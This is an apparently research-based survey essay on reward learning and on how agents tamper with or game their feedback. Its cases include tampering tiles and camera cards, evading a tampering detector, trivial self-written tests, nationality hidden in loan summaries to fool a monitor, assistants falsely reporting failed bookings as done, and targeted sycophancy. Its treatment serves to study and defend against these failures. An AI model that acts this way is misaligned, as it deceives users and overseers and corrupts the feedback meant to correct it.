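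Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner will connect them. Suppose a supervisor orders paper clips every Monday. They may want paper clips and choose sensibly, hate paper clips and always choose what they like least, or have no preferences and order out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same orders indefinitely. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, including everything the person would say about their own wishes if asked, so more observations or interviews can't show which description is correct.

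When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sensible supervisor and the perverse one are almost equally simple, because reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner turns one description into the other. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy is about as simple as any description that fits. By contrast, a description most people would accept has to include many details about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

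Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the acceptable description is more complex, and their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. The results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since we could invent one in which the acceptable description is a single character. But the perverse supervisor is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

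People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone, and suggest building a minimal set of these into machines. It would be easy to start by assuming that people don't systematically choose what they like least, but much harder to decide which of someone's habits are mistakes.

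This limits how far an agent can correct its own model. Taylor asked in 2016 whether a robot that made bad predictions would eventually replace its model, and sometimes it could. Her robot expects a "yes" 44% of the time, so it would give ten people all saying "yes" after a dose a probability of less than one in 3,000, assuming that their preferences were independent. If it saw this happen and its prior included a model in which heroin always produces a "yes", it would soon favour that model. But the last two agents in the table both predict the "yes" perfectly and disagree only about what it means, so no prediction will show which one is right.

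### What reward data can identify

Suppose the designers have settled on a bridging assumption and it is correct. The data may still leave several reward functions possible. In a common model, people choose better actions more often, but not always. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation between choices and values in this model:

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

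Here, π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the long-run value of doing so. Someone who chooses tea three times as often as coffee values tea more by log 3, or about 1.1. We can't tell from this how much they value either drink in absolute terms, and Q also includes the value of whatever they expect to happen afterwards. To recover beliefs as well as preferences, researchers need to make an assumption in advance. For example, if they assume that a serving tennis player cares only about winning the game, they can study what the player believes.

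*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under this model, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", which assigns a number to each situation. Suppose we add that number to the person's reward when they enter the situation and subtract it when they leave, adjusting for any discounting of later rewards. The two changes cancel out, so the person behaves the same way.

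In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed what different kinds of data cannot settle about the reward function, even in unlimited amounts, and when this matters. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, the agent can use any of them. On their account, an agent can learn enough for its task without learning the true reward function.

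The remaining ambiguity becomes dangerous when the situation changes. Suppose a vending machine gives paper clips half the time and pencils the other half. A supervisor's use of it shows only the average value they place on the two. They might value paper clips at 10 and pencils at 0, the reverse, or both at 5. A robot that only operates the machine for them doesn't need to know which, but it would if it could fetch either item itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the standard models can't guarantee good behaviour once the effects of actions, or the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards, differ from those in training.

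Other kinds of feedback have similar limits. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers human evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. Even if the system has an accurate model of what they see, their feedback may fit several reward functions, and the best policy for one can be very bad according to another. Still, in a small experiment, a system that accounted for the evaluators' limited view did better than one that ignored it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human comparisons can produce useful policies but only partly identifies the reward behind the comparisons.

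*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what works for them. If we know only that their mistakes become less serious on average, we generally can't recover their full preferences, because they may stop trying inferior options without revealing how they rank them. If we also assume that they choose better actions more often at every stage, we can recover their preferences, with accuracy that depends on how often they visited each situation. But people would have to know the value of every action already to choose in exactly that way.

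### How much error the standard models tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model produce small errors in the reward the agent infers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a model in which people always act optimally tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, tolerates many kinds. For example, if the agent misjudges how random a person's choices are, it scales all its reward estimates by the same positive number, which doesn't change which policy is best.

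Other small errors do much more damage. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are opposites. If the agent is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can be at least 0.5. Bonuses and penalties that cancel at one discount rate leave a remainder at another, and they can be large enough for that remainder to outweigh everything else.

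These are worst-case results, and the worst cases may be rare. Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can lead to a very large error, but their proof uses reward functions under which almost nothing matters to the person. They accept that few people are likely to have such preferences. Their results rule out a general guarantee but do not show how large the error will be for a typical person.

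*AssistanceZero* (2025) provides some experimental evidence from assistants trained to help simulated humans build structures out of blocks. Each was tested with eight different models of human behaviour. The best assistants had trained with models that combined imitation of real players with planning, while the worst had trained with models that treated people as rational, or as rational with random slips. All the assistants played a proper assistance game, so the differences came from what they assumed about people.

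### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can also write down the wrong reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well in tests on terrain with only grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

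Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The probability that a designer writes a given reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true value of the behaviour it would produce in that environment and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one.

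Suppose the engineer can either penalise grass, which sends the robot on a detour, or leave grass out, which sends it across the lawn. If she dislikes driving on grass, the detour is worth 2 points more to her. If she doesn't mind, the short cut is worth 1 point more. With β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 in the first case and 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27 in the second. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the penalty becomes about 77% confident that she dislikes driving on grass. Its beliefs about lava don't change. The test environment had no lava, so her opinion of it didn't affect what she wrote.

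A robot that takes the written reward literally wrongly treats lava as harmless, whereas one that uses inverse reward design learns nothing about lava but registers its uncertainty, so it can ask for help or choose a route that is safe either way. In simulated worlds with lava, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots using this method with cautious planning did substantially better than ones that followed the written reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to label lava and they had to work from raw sensor readings. The robot also cannot rig its evidence, because the engineer wrote the reward before the robot started work.

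Inverse reward design shows that an agent can learn from a misspecified reward, but the method needs its own bridging assumption. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the robot must already know, including which rewards the designer could have written and how an agent would behave under each. The robot also has to be right about how carefully the designer worked. For example, the programmer who mixed up diamonds and rocks wrote a reward that fails even in its intended environment. A robot that assumed the programmer had tested that reward would conclude, with some confidence, that the user wants rocks.

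## Feedback channels and the ways an agent can tamper with them

The robot in the lava example could misread its engineer's reward but couldn't alter it. Most feedback arrives while the agent is acting, through a channel the agent can often access, such as a message line, a rating form or a stored reward program.

### When a channel carries information

A feedback channel gives an agent information about the intended goal only if the channel's output varies with that goal under the policy the agent follows. Suppose a supervisor is equally likely to want paper clips or pencils, and names the item they want 90% of the time. Hearing "paper clips" raises the agent's belief that the supervisor wants paper clips from 50% to 90%. The answer provides about 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle the question.

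Now suppose the robot can make the message line read "paper clips" whatever the supervisor types. If it does this, "paper clips" arrives with probability 1 in both cases, and Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%, so the message provides no information. A robot that took the message at face value would still become 90% confident that its supervisor wanted paper clips.

Partial interference makes only the forged answer less reliable. If the robot forges an answer of "paper clips" half the time, someone who reads the log without knowing when it did so should be only 63% confident in an entry of "paper clips". An entry of "pencils" is as reliable as before, because the robot never forges that answer.

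An answer sent through a feedback channel is no less informative because the agent could have forged it, provided the agent didn't tamper with the channel. But whether the process is riggable depends on every policy the agent could have followed. An agent can therefore get real evidence about its goal from a riggable process, as long as it doesn't rig it.

### The password bot

A small change in what an agent can do may let it tamper with a feedback channel. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong imagines a bot that guards the secret parts of an online forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it judges this by whether they know the password, "Fidelio". At first it only waits for users to type something. Armstrong then lets it send one fixed message asking for the password. The process is still unriggable, because the message doesn't affect who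 knows the password. Finally, he lets the bot send any message. The bot can now earn the most reward by telling everyone the password and letting them all in.

Suppose the owner has authorised 10 of the forum's 100 users, and only those 10 know the password. While the bot can send only the fixed message, anyone who types the correct password must be authorised. Once the bot has told everyone the password, all 100 users can type it, so typing it doesn't change the 10% probability that a user is authorised.

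A commenter objected that the password was always a poor measure, since the owner wants to admit authorised people, not people who know a word. Whether the bot has changed anyone's rights depends on what gives a person the right to enter. If knowing the password does, the bot gives people that right by telling them the password, much as the agent with the lever turns tails into heads. But if the right comes from the owner's authorisation, the bot has only destroyed the evidence of who is authorised.

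The fixed message also influences the channel, since some users type the password only because the bot asked for it. But it makes the channel more informative, because authorised users who would have stayed silent now identify themselves.

### Tampering with the function, the feedback and the inputs

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into interference with the implemented reward function and interference with its inputs. They class interference with the feedback that trains the function as the first kind, but it has a different effect on what the agent can learn.

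Their definition of tampering refers to the designers' intentions. Designers expect the implemented reward function to match the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the code alone and not avoiding the user. An agent tampers with the function if it makes one of these conditions fail. An observer couldn't identify tampering from the agent's movements alone, and would also need to know which parts of the environment the designers meant to serve as the reward function.

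In one version of the world of rocks and diamonds, one floor tile sets the points for each rock in the goal area and another sets the points for each diamond. Standing on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The tiles wrongly favour rocks at the start, but a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both tiles to +1 and collecting everything. This replaces the agent's goal without destroying the evidence about the intended one, since the agent could still find out that the user wants only diamonds.

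An agent can also interfere with the feedback, for example by walking around the user to avoid being corrected. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs an update of its own that always gives the maximum reward. The forged update would be the same whatever the manufacturer wanted, so it provides no evidence about the intended goal. If the agent installs updates automatically, the forged update also replaces its goal.

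An agent can tamper with the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In a third version of the gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if taping small pictures to its camera lens. It covers its view with them, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward. Similarly, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The car's reward function still rewards reaching the destination, but receives false information about where the car is.

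| Target of the tampering | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Setting both tiles to +1 | Replaces the agent's goal |
| Feedback that trains the function | Forging the manufacturer's update | Destroys evidence about the goal |
| Inputs to the function | Taping pictures of diamonds to the lens | Leaves the goal intact and falsifies the facts |

The last row applies to an agent whose goal is already settled. If the agent is still working out its goal from its rewards, false inputs also corrupt its evidence about the goal. For example, it could take a high reward for a view full of pictures as evidence that people want pictures.

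### What it means to have an incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

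Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal, or an incentive to cause an event, if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In a diagram, the incentive requires a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. For the robot that takes its supervisor's answer at face value, the path runs from its question to the answer, then to its reward function, and then to its reward. Without such a path, the robot would have no incentive to influence the answer. But a path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has no reason to change it.

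When every path from a piece of feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This condition holds for an agent that treats the user's wishes as a fixed unknown, provided the feedback doesn't affect the world in other ways. The user's answer is useful to such an agent only because it helps the agent decide what to make. In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can.

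This agent has an incentive to learn and none to mislead itself. But Everitt and colleagues warn that its incentive to get information might be so strong that it interrogates the user by force, and that it depends on its designers to supply the right bridging assumption.

### Rewards that only report on themselves

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is often the agent's only evidence about what people want. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked how well an agent can do when that evidence may be false. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that its reward sensor short-circuits and gives the maximum reading when it stands in the shower. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it.

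"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can do well in general if any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything about its world from the start. Under these conditions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

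The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. The corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave the same way in both. If it averages 0.8 points of true reward per step in one world, it averages 0.2 in the other. The robot can't rule out that the reading in the shower is correct and the reward it gets for baking cakes is false. The same difficulty arose with the perverse supervisor, where reversing two hidden things at once left the visible behaviour unchanged.

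Limiting the corruption isn't enough to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also consider worlds where at most a few states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even in these worlds, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it, can do almost as badly as possible. It learns each state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't use observations from other states to detect a false reading in a corrupt one.

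A robot can check a reward reading against reports from other places. Suppose it gets a reading of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the study, and knows that at most one room gives false readings. Both readings could be right, both rooms could really be worth 0, or both could really be worth 1. But if each room gives readings for both rooms, and the robot is told in each that the kitchen is worth 0 and the study is worth 1, it can be certain that these values are right, because they could be wrong only if both rooms gave false readings.

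More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it receives reports of each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, reports from three different states are enough, because at least two will be correct. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of feedback decoupled. Demonstrations, stories and careful human evaluations can provide it, since they give an agent information about situations it isn't in.

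The guarantee makes this a case of learning, but it depends on the assumption that reports are corrupted because of where the agent is when it receives them. A faulty sensor in the shower fits this assumption, but a supervisor who is wrong about showers does not, because they will repeat the mistake in every room. If the agent can take control of enough sources, it can make their reports outweigh the reports from uncorrupted sources.

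### The signal and what it stands for

Even if a feedback channel has never malfunctioned, the agent may be unsure what its signals refer to. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent learning its goal from observations can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because they are pleased with something in the world, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward. They argue that no observation can refute this conclusion.

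In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the set-up with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent learns which actions make the number rise. While the camera has a clear view, two interpretations of the agent's goal fit every reward it has received: to raise the number on the box, or to raise the number the program reads from the camera.

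The interpretations imply different rewards if the agent tapes a card with "1" on it over the lens. Suppose the world is at 0.4 and honest work would raise it to 0.6. If the agent gives probability p to the camera interpretation, it expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.4 from taping up the card and 0.6 from working, so it prefers the card when p is above one third. If it could do both, the card would be worth using at any p above zero.

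An agent in this position hasn't learned the intended goal even before it tampers with the camera, because its evidence never supported that goal over the goal of getting the signal. Adding more sources of feedback doesn't necessarily help, since the agent could suppose that its goal is to get positive feedback from all of them.

According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Their conclusion depends on assumptions about the agent and its surroundings. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* describes two of these assumptions, that the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, which simple systems lack, and that an advanced agent can usually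 beat a weaker opponent when winning is possible.

A more basic dispute is whether such a system would pursue reward at all. Hear This Idea raises the objection that training a system with rewards doesn't automatically make it want them. Reward strengthens behaviour that occurred in training, so a system that never covered the camera may have no tendency to cover it. The argument applies most directly to an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans to satisfy them.

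The agent's prior matters too. If designers could give it a strong enough initial bias towards the box, p would stay low and the card would be less attractive. The data wouldn't justify this bias, which would be a bridging assumption that the designers would have to get right.

### Taking away the motive

One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function is to have it judge its plans by its current function. But like the delivery robot, such an agent may avoid correction. In the gridworld, Everitt and colleagues' version of this agent stays away from the user and gathers rocks.

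They also describe a version that plans as if its current function will guide all its future actions, even though it won't. This agent neither avoids the user nor deliberately steps on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. It has no motive to tamper or to find out what the user wants, so it learns only if its route happens to take it past the user.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. But designers would need to read those beliefs correctly, and the method doesn't help the agent learn whether people want diamonds.

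### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method for agents that can corrupt all their feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its long-term effects. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

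Suppose an agent can either work or kick the device that stores its supervisor's ratings. The supervisor rates working 1 and kicking 0, but each kick adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that gets a rating for the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for kicking, so it learns to kick. A decoupled agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it kicks half the time, the kicks add an average of 5 to every rating. It receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about kicking, so it learns to work.

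Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between the blocks in each pair stores a feedback rating, which the agent can change by pushing the blocks. The table shows the results for one task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
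| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and considering only one step at a time, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The remaining 6% matches the rate for an agent that gained nothing by moving the blocks. The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time.

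These results are encouraging, but the simulated supervisor was unusually good because its ratings came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards. *REALab* (2020) also acknowledges that the blocks play a smaller part in the agent's tasks than people would in real tasks, which makes tampering less likely.

Decoupled approval can remove the agent's motive to tamper and also make the process count as learning. In the kicking example, the difference between the two average ratings still reflects the supervisor's opinion, so the agent gets information from a channel it is corrupting. But if it kicked at every step and each kick replaced the rating with a fixed number, it would still have no reason to prefer kicking, but it couldn't learn that it should work.

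The guarantee holds only if tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that changes its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The comparison between actions stays the same if the user rates every action higher by the same amount, but changes if the user comes to prefer whatever is easy for the assistant.

An action may also raise only its own rating. If kicking added 10 to ratings of kicking and nothing to ratings of work, an agent that kicked half the time would receive 5 for kicking and 1 for working. But it would still learn to work if it kicked less than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method still works when the agent rarely chooses such actions, but they haven't proved it.

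### MONA

An agent can also prepare to manipulate its feedback several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this in *MONA* with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, but their method credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. They use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's current judgement.

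In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the programming easy. Such a test might check only that an empty list gives zero, which a program that always returns zero will pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward on the official measure but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

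In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor missed it. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

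MONA removes an incentive to tamper with feedback without changing how feedback determines the reward. The model's own tests still decide how its program is scored, so the scoring process is as riggable as before, and the model could still lower the standard by writing weak tests. But weak tests no longer bring a later benefit, so the model has less reason to write them. Under the policy it actually follows, its tests are therefore better evidence of whether the program works.

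How much MONA helps depends on the overseer. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan points out to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, that if the first reward measured only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones. Lindner agrees, but thinks the language model that graded the tests also had some preference for thorough ones. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The model sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test.

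The overseer must also base its judgement on predicted outcomes rather than observed ones. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from them, the hidden signals returned. The drawback of relying on prediction is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise.

Filan raises a harder case, developing an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer might correctly foresee that a plan will lead to high reward without noticing that the reward comes from manipulation. They would then approve the plan's first step because of that predicted reward. Lindner considers this unlikely when the overseer imagines the consequences personally, but accepts that it could happen if they relied on a prediction market. Traders might foresee the high reward, and the overseer would see only the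 price.

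## Gamed feedback in the training of language models

The agents in REALab changed their ratings by pushing blocks, but a language model can affect its feedback just by writing the answers that people judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers written by the language model, and a reward model learns from those choices and is later used to train the language model. The reward model and the language model (the policy) both learn, but they can learn different things when the feedback is flawed.

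### A keyword that comes with better answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a language model whose good answers had an irrelevant feature that its poor answers lacked. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on helpful answers containing the word "AI" and worse answers without it. The pattern appeared mainly when a prompt included "can you", a phrase they chose as a hidden trigger.

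They then ran RLHF on this model. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Human raters in a separate survey produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

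When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the keyword, it chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of 1,000 matched pairs.

The usual formula for reward models shows how large this error is. It converts the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A:

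P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

The reward model gave keyword answers an average score of 5.84 and the matched plain answers 5.23. By the formula, this gap of 0.61 means a 65% chance that the rater prefers the keyword answer. To match GPT-4.1's actual choices, the reward model would have had to score the keyword answer about 1.35 points lower than the plain one.

Hahm and colleagues optimised the language model in three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains it on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Best-of-N selection draws N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under PPO and DPO,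 and from 0.20 to 0.60 with best-of-16 selection. The answers also got better, so the model learned both to write more helpfully and to mention AI.

### What the reward model got wrong

The keyword did predict which of these answers would win, but the reward model wrongly treated it as part of the reason they won. Suppose a Bayesian learner assigns equal probability to two theories, that the judge cares only about quality and that the judge cares only about the keyword. If every good answer contains the keyword and no poor one does, both theories predict the same winner, so the probabilities stay equal however many pairs the learner sees. To distinguish the theories, it needs two equally good answers of which only one has the keyword. An ordinary reward model produces a single score instead of tracking both theories, and it gives credit to whatever helps predict the winners.

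The keyword also spread when the reward model had not mistakenly learned to favor it. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four reward models that other researchers had trained. In matched pairs, all four preferred the answer without the keyword. The keyword still became more common, because the language model seldom wrote a good answer without it, so the best answers available usually contained it.

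In the opposite experiment, Hahm and colleagues used reward models fitted to the skewed pairs to train two ordinary models that had no link between quality and the keyword. The keyword also became more common in these models' outputs, but the increase was much smaller. The table compares the main variations.

| Language model | Method | Keyword rate before | Keyword rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
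| Strong link, after the trigger phrase | PPO or DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Strong link, after the trigger phrase | Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Strong link, for all prompts | Best of 16 | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Weak link | Best of 16 | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no link | PPO with a skewed reward model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no link | PPO with a skewed reward model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

When Hahm and colleagues made good and poor answers equally likely to contain the keyword, selection didn't raise the rate. But mixing just 5% skewed pairs into an ordinary dataset produced an effect about as large as the original.

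### Whether the process was riggable

Hahm and colleagues changed how the language model wrote its answers but kept the same judge, so their experiments show almost directly whether the policy shifts the expected reward function. When quality and the keyword were strongly linked, the pairs favoured the keyword by 41.21% to 0.12%. When the link was weak, the figures were 22.56% and 0.66%, and with no link the pairs leaned slightly the other way. The difference came from the policy, so the process is riggable.

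Most RLHF is probably also riggable to some degree, because a reward model's errors depend on which answers it has seen. But riggability doesn't require a motive. The researchers built in the link between quality and the keyword, and nothing suggests the model was trying to protect a preference for the word. Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training.

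The test also misses part of the problem. The four outside reward models were finished before the language model wrote anything, so the process was uninfluenceable by the formal definitions, but the keyword still spread.

After each round, Hahm and colleagues added new comparisons between answers written by the best model so far, then trained a new reward model. The best model used the keyword in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained it, and the combined data favoured it less. By the fifth round the keyword spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features also limited the keyword rate, to 0.59 and 0.67, but the models trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword rate reached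 1.00.

### Users who reward bad advice

Companies can also train assistants on users' reactions. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it may have a good deal about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected ratings of the newest version and trained it again. They used no separate reward model, so the ratings trained the policy directly.

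Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if told about one. An advice assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices, because the simulated users who took the risk had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. In therapy-style conversations, users who wanted to continue a harmful habit approved of encouragement, and the model learned to provide it.

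The ratings went wrong in different ways. The user with the failed booking would probably have given a thumbs-down if they had known about it, so the assistant had corrupted the evidence of how well it had served them. The advice assistant changed what the user did, and the user then sincerely rated the result, just as the coin really did show heads after the agent pulled the lever. The therapy user wanted encouragement before the model said anything, and their rating accurately reflected what they wanted to hear. The mistake was treating it as evidence of what would help them, so this is misspecified feedback, even though the model's behaviour looks like manipulation.

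Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned which users would reward bad advice, recognising them from details of their background, and still gave the rest appropriate advice. When the researchers wrote two user descriptions that differed only in character traits, the model encouraged one user's habit but not the other's. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

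The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data did little to improve the therapy model, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The experiments involved no real users, so they show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how common the ratings are.

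### When the model can't tell users apart

A model can target particular users only if it has some clue about what each of them wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users whose goals it couldn't see. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and scored its answers against the community's verdicts.

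The share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared rose by 3 to 4 percentage points with each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the share cleared rose by about 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by about 13 among those who didn't.

The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have recognised fault as well as before and cleared people more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with a measure from signal detection theory:

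d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here, H is the share of blameless posters the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.69. If H rose to 75% and F to 49%, d′ would be almost the same, but the model would be clearing many more at-fault posters. Training similarly made the model more likely to clear both groups, and d′ did not fall.

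So the model could still recognise fault but had learned to act on that recognition less often. Like the agent with a blended reward function, it served an average of several goals. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model cleared users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with the others. In both cases, its verdicts followed fault no more closely than before training.

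The effect persisted when a rating of the whole conversation replaced the emotional reward, even though the rating instructions didn't mention agreeing with the user. Under this rating, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% increased the clearance rate by 13 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17 points under the emotional reward. The rating model's input included users' reactions in the conversation, so their private wishes could still affect the reward.

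Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which rewarded users' clicks. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also explained that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It tests new models on a small number of users, with measures that include the same clicks. A model that had learned to please users who click would tend to do well in such a test.

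### Automatic graders

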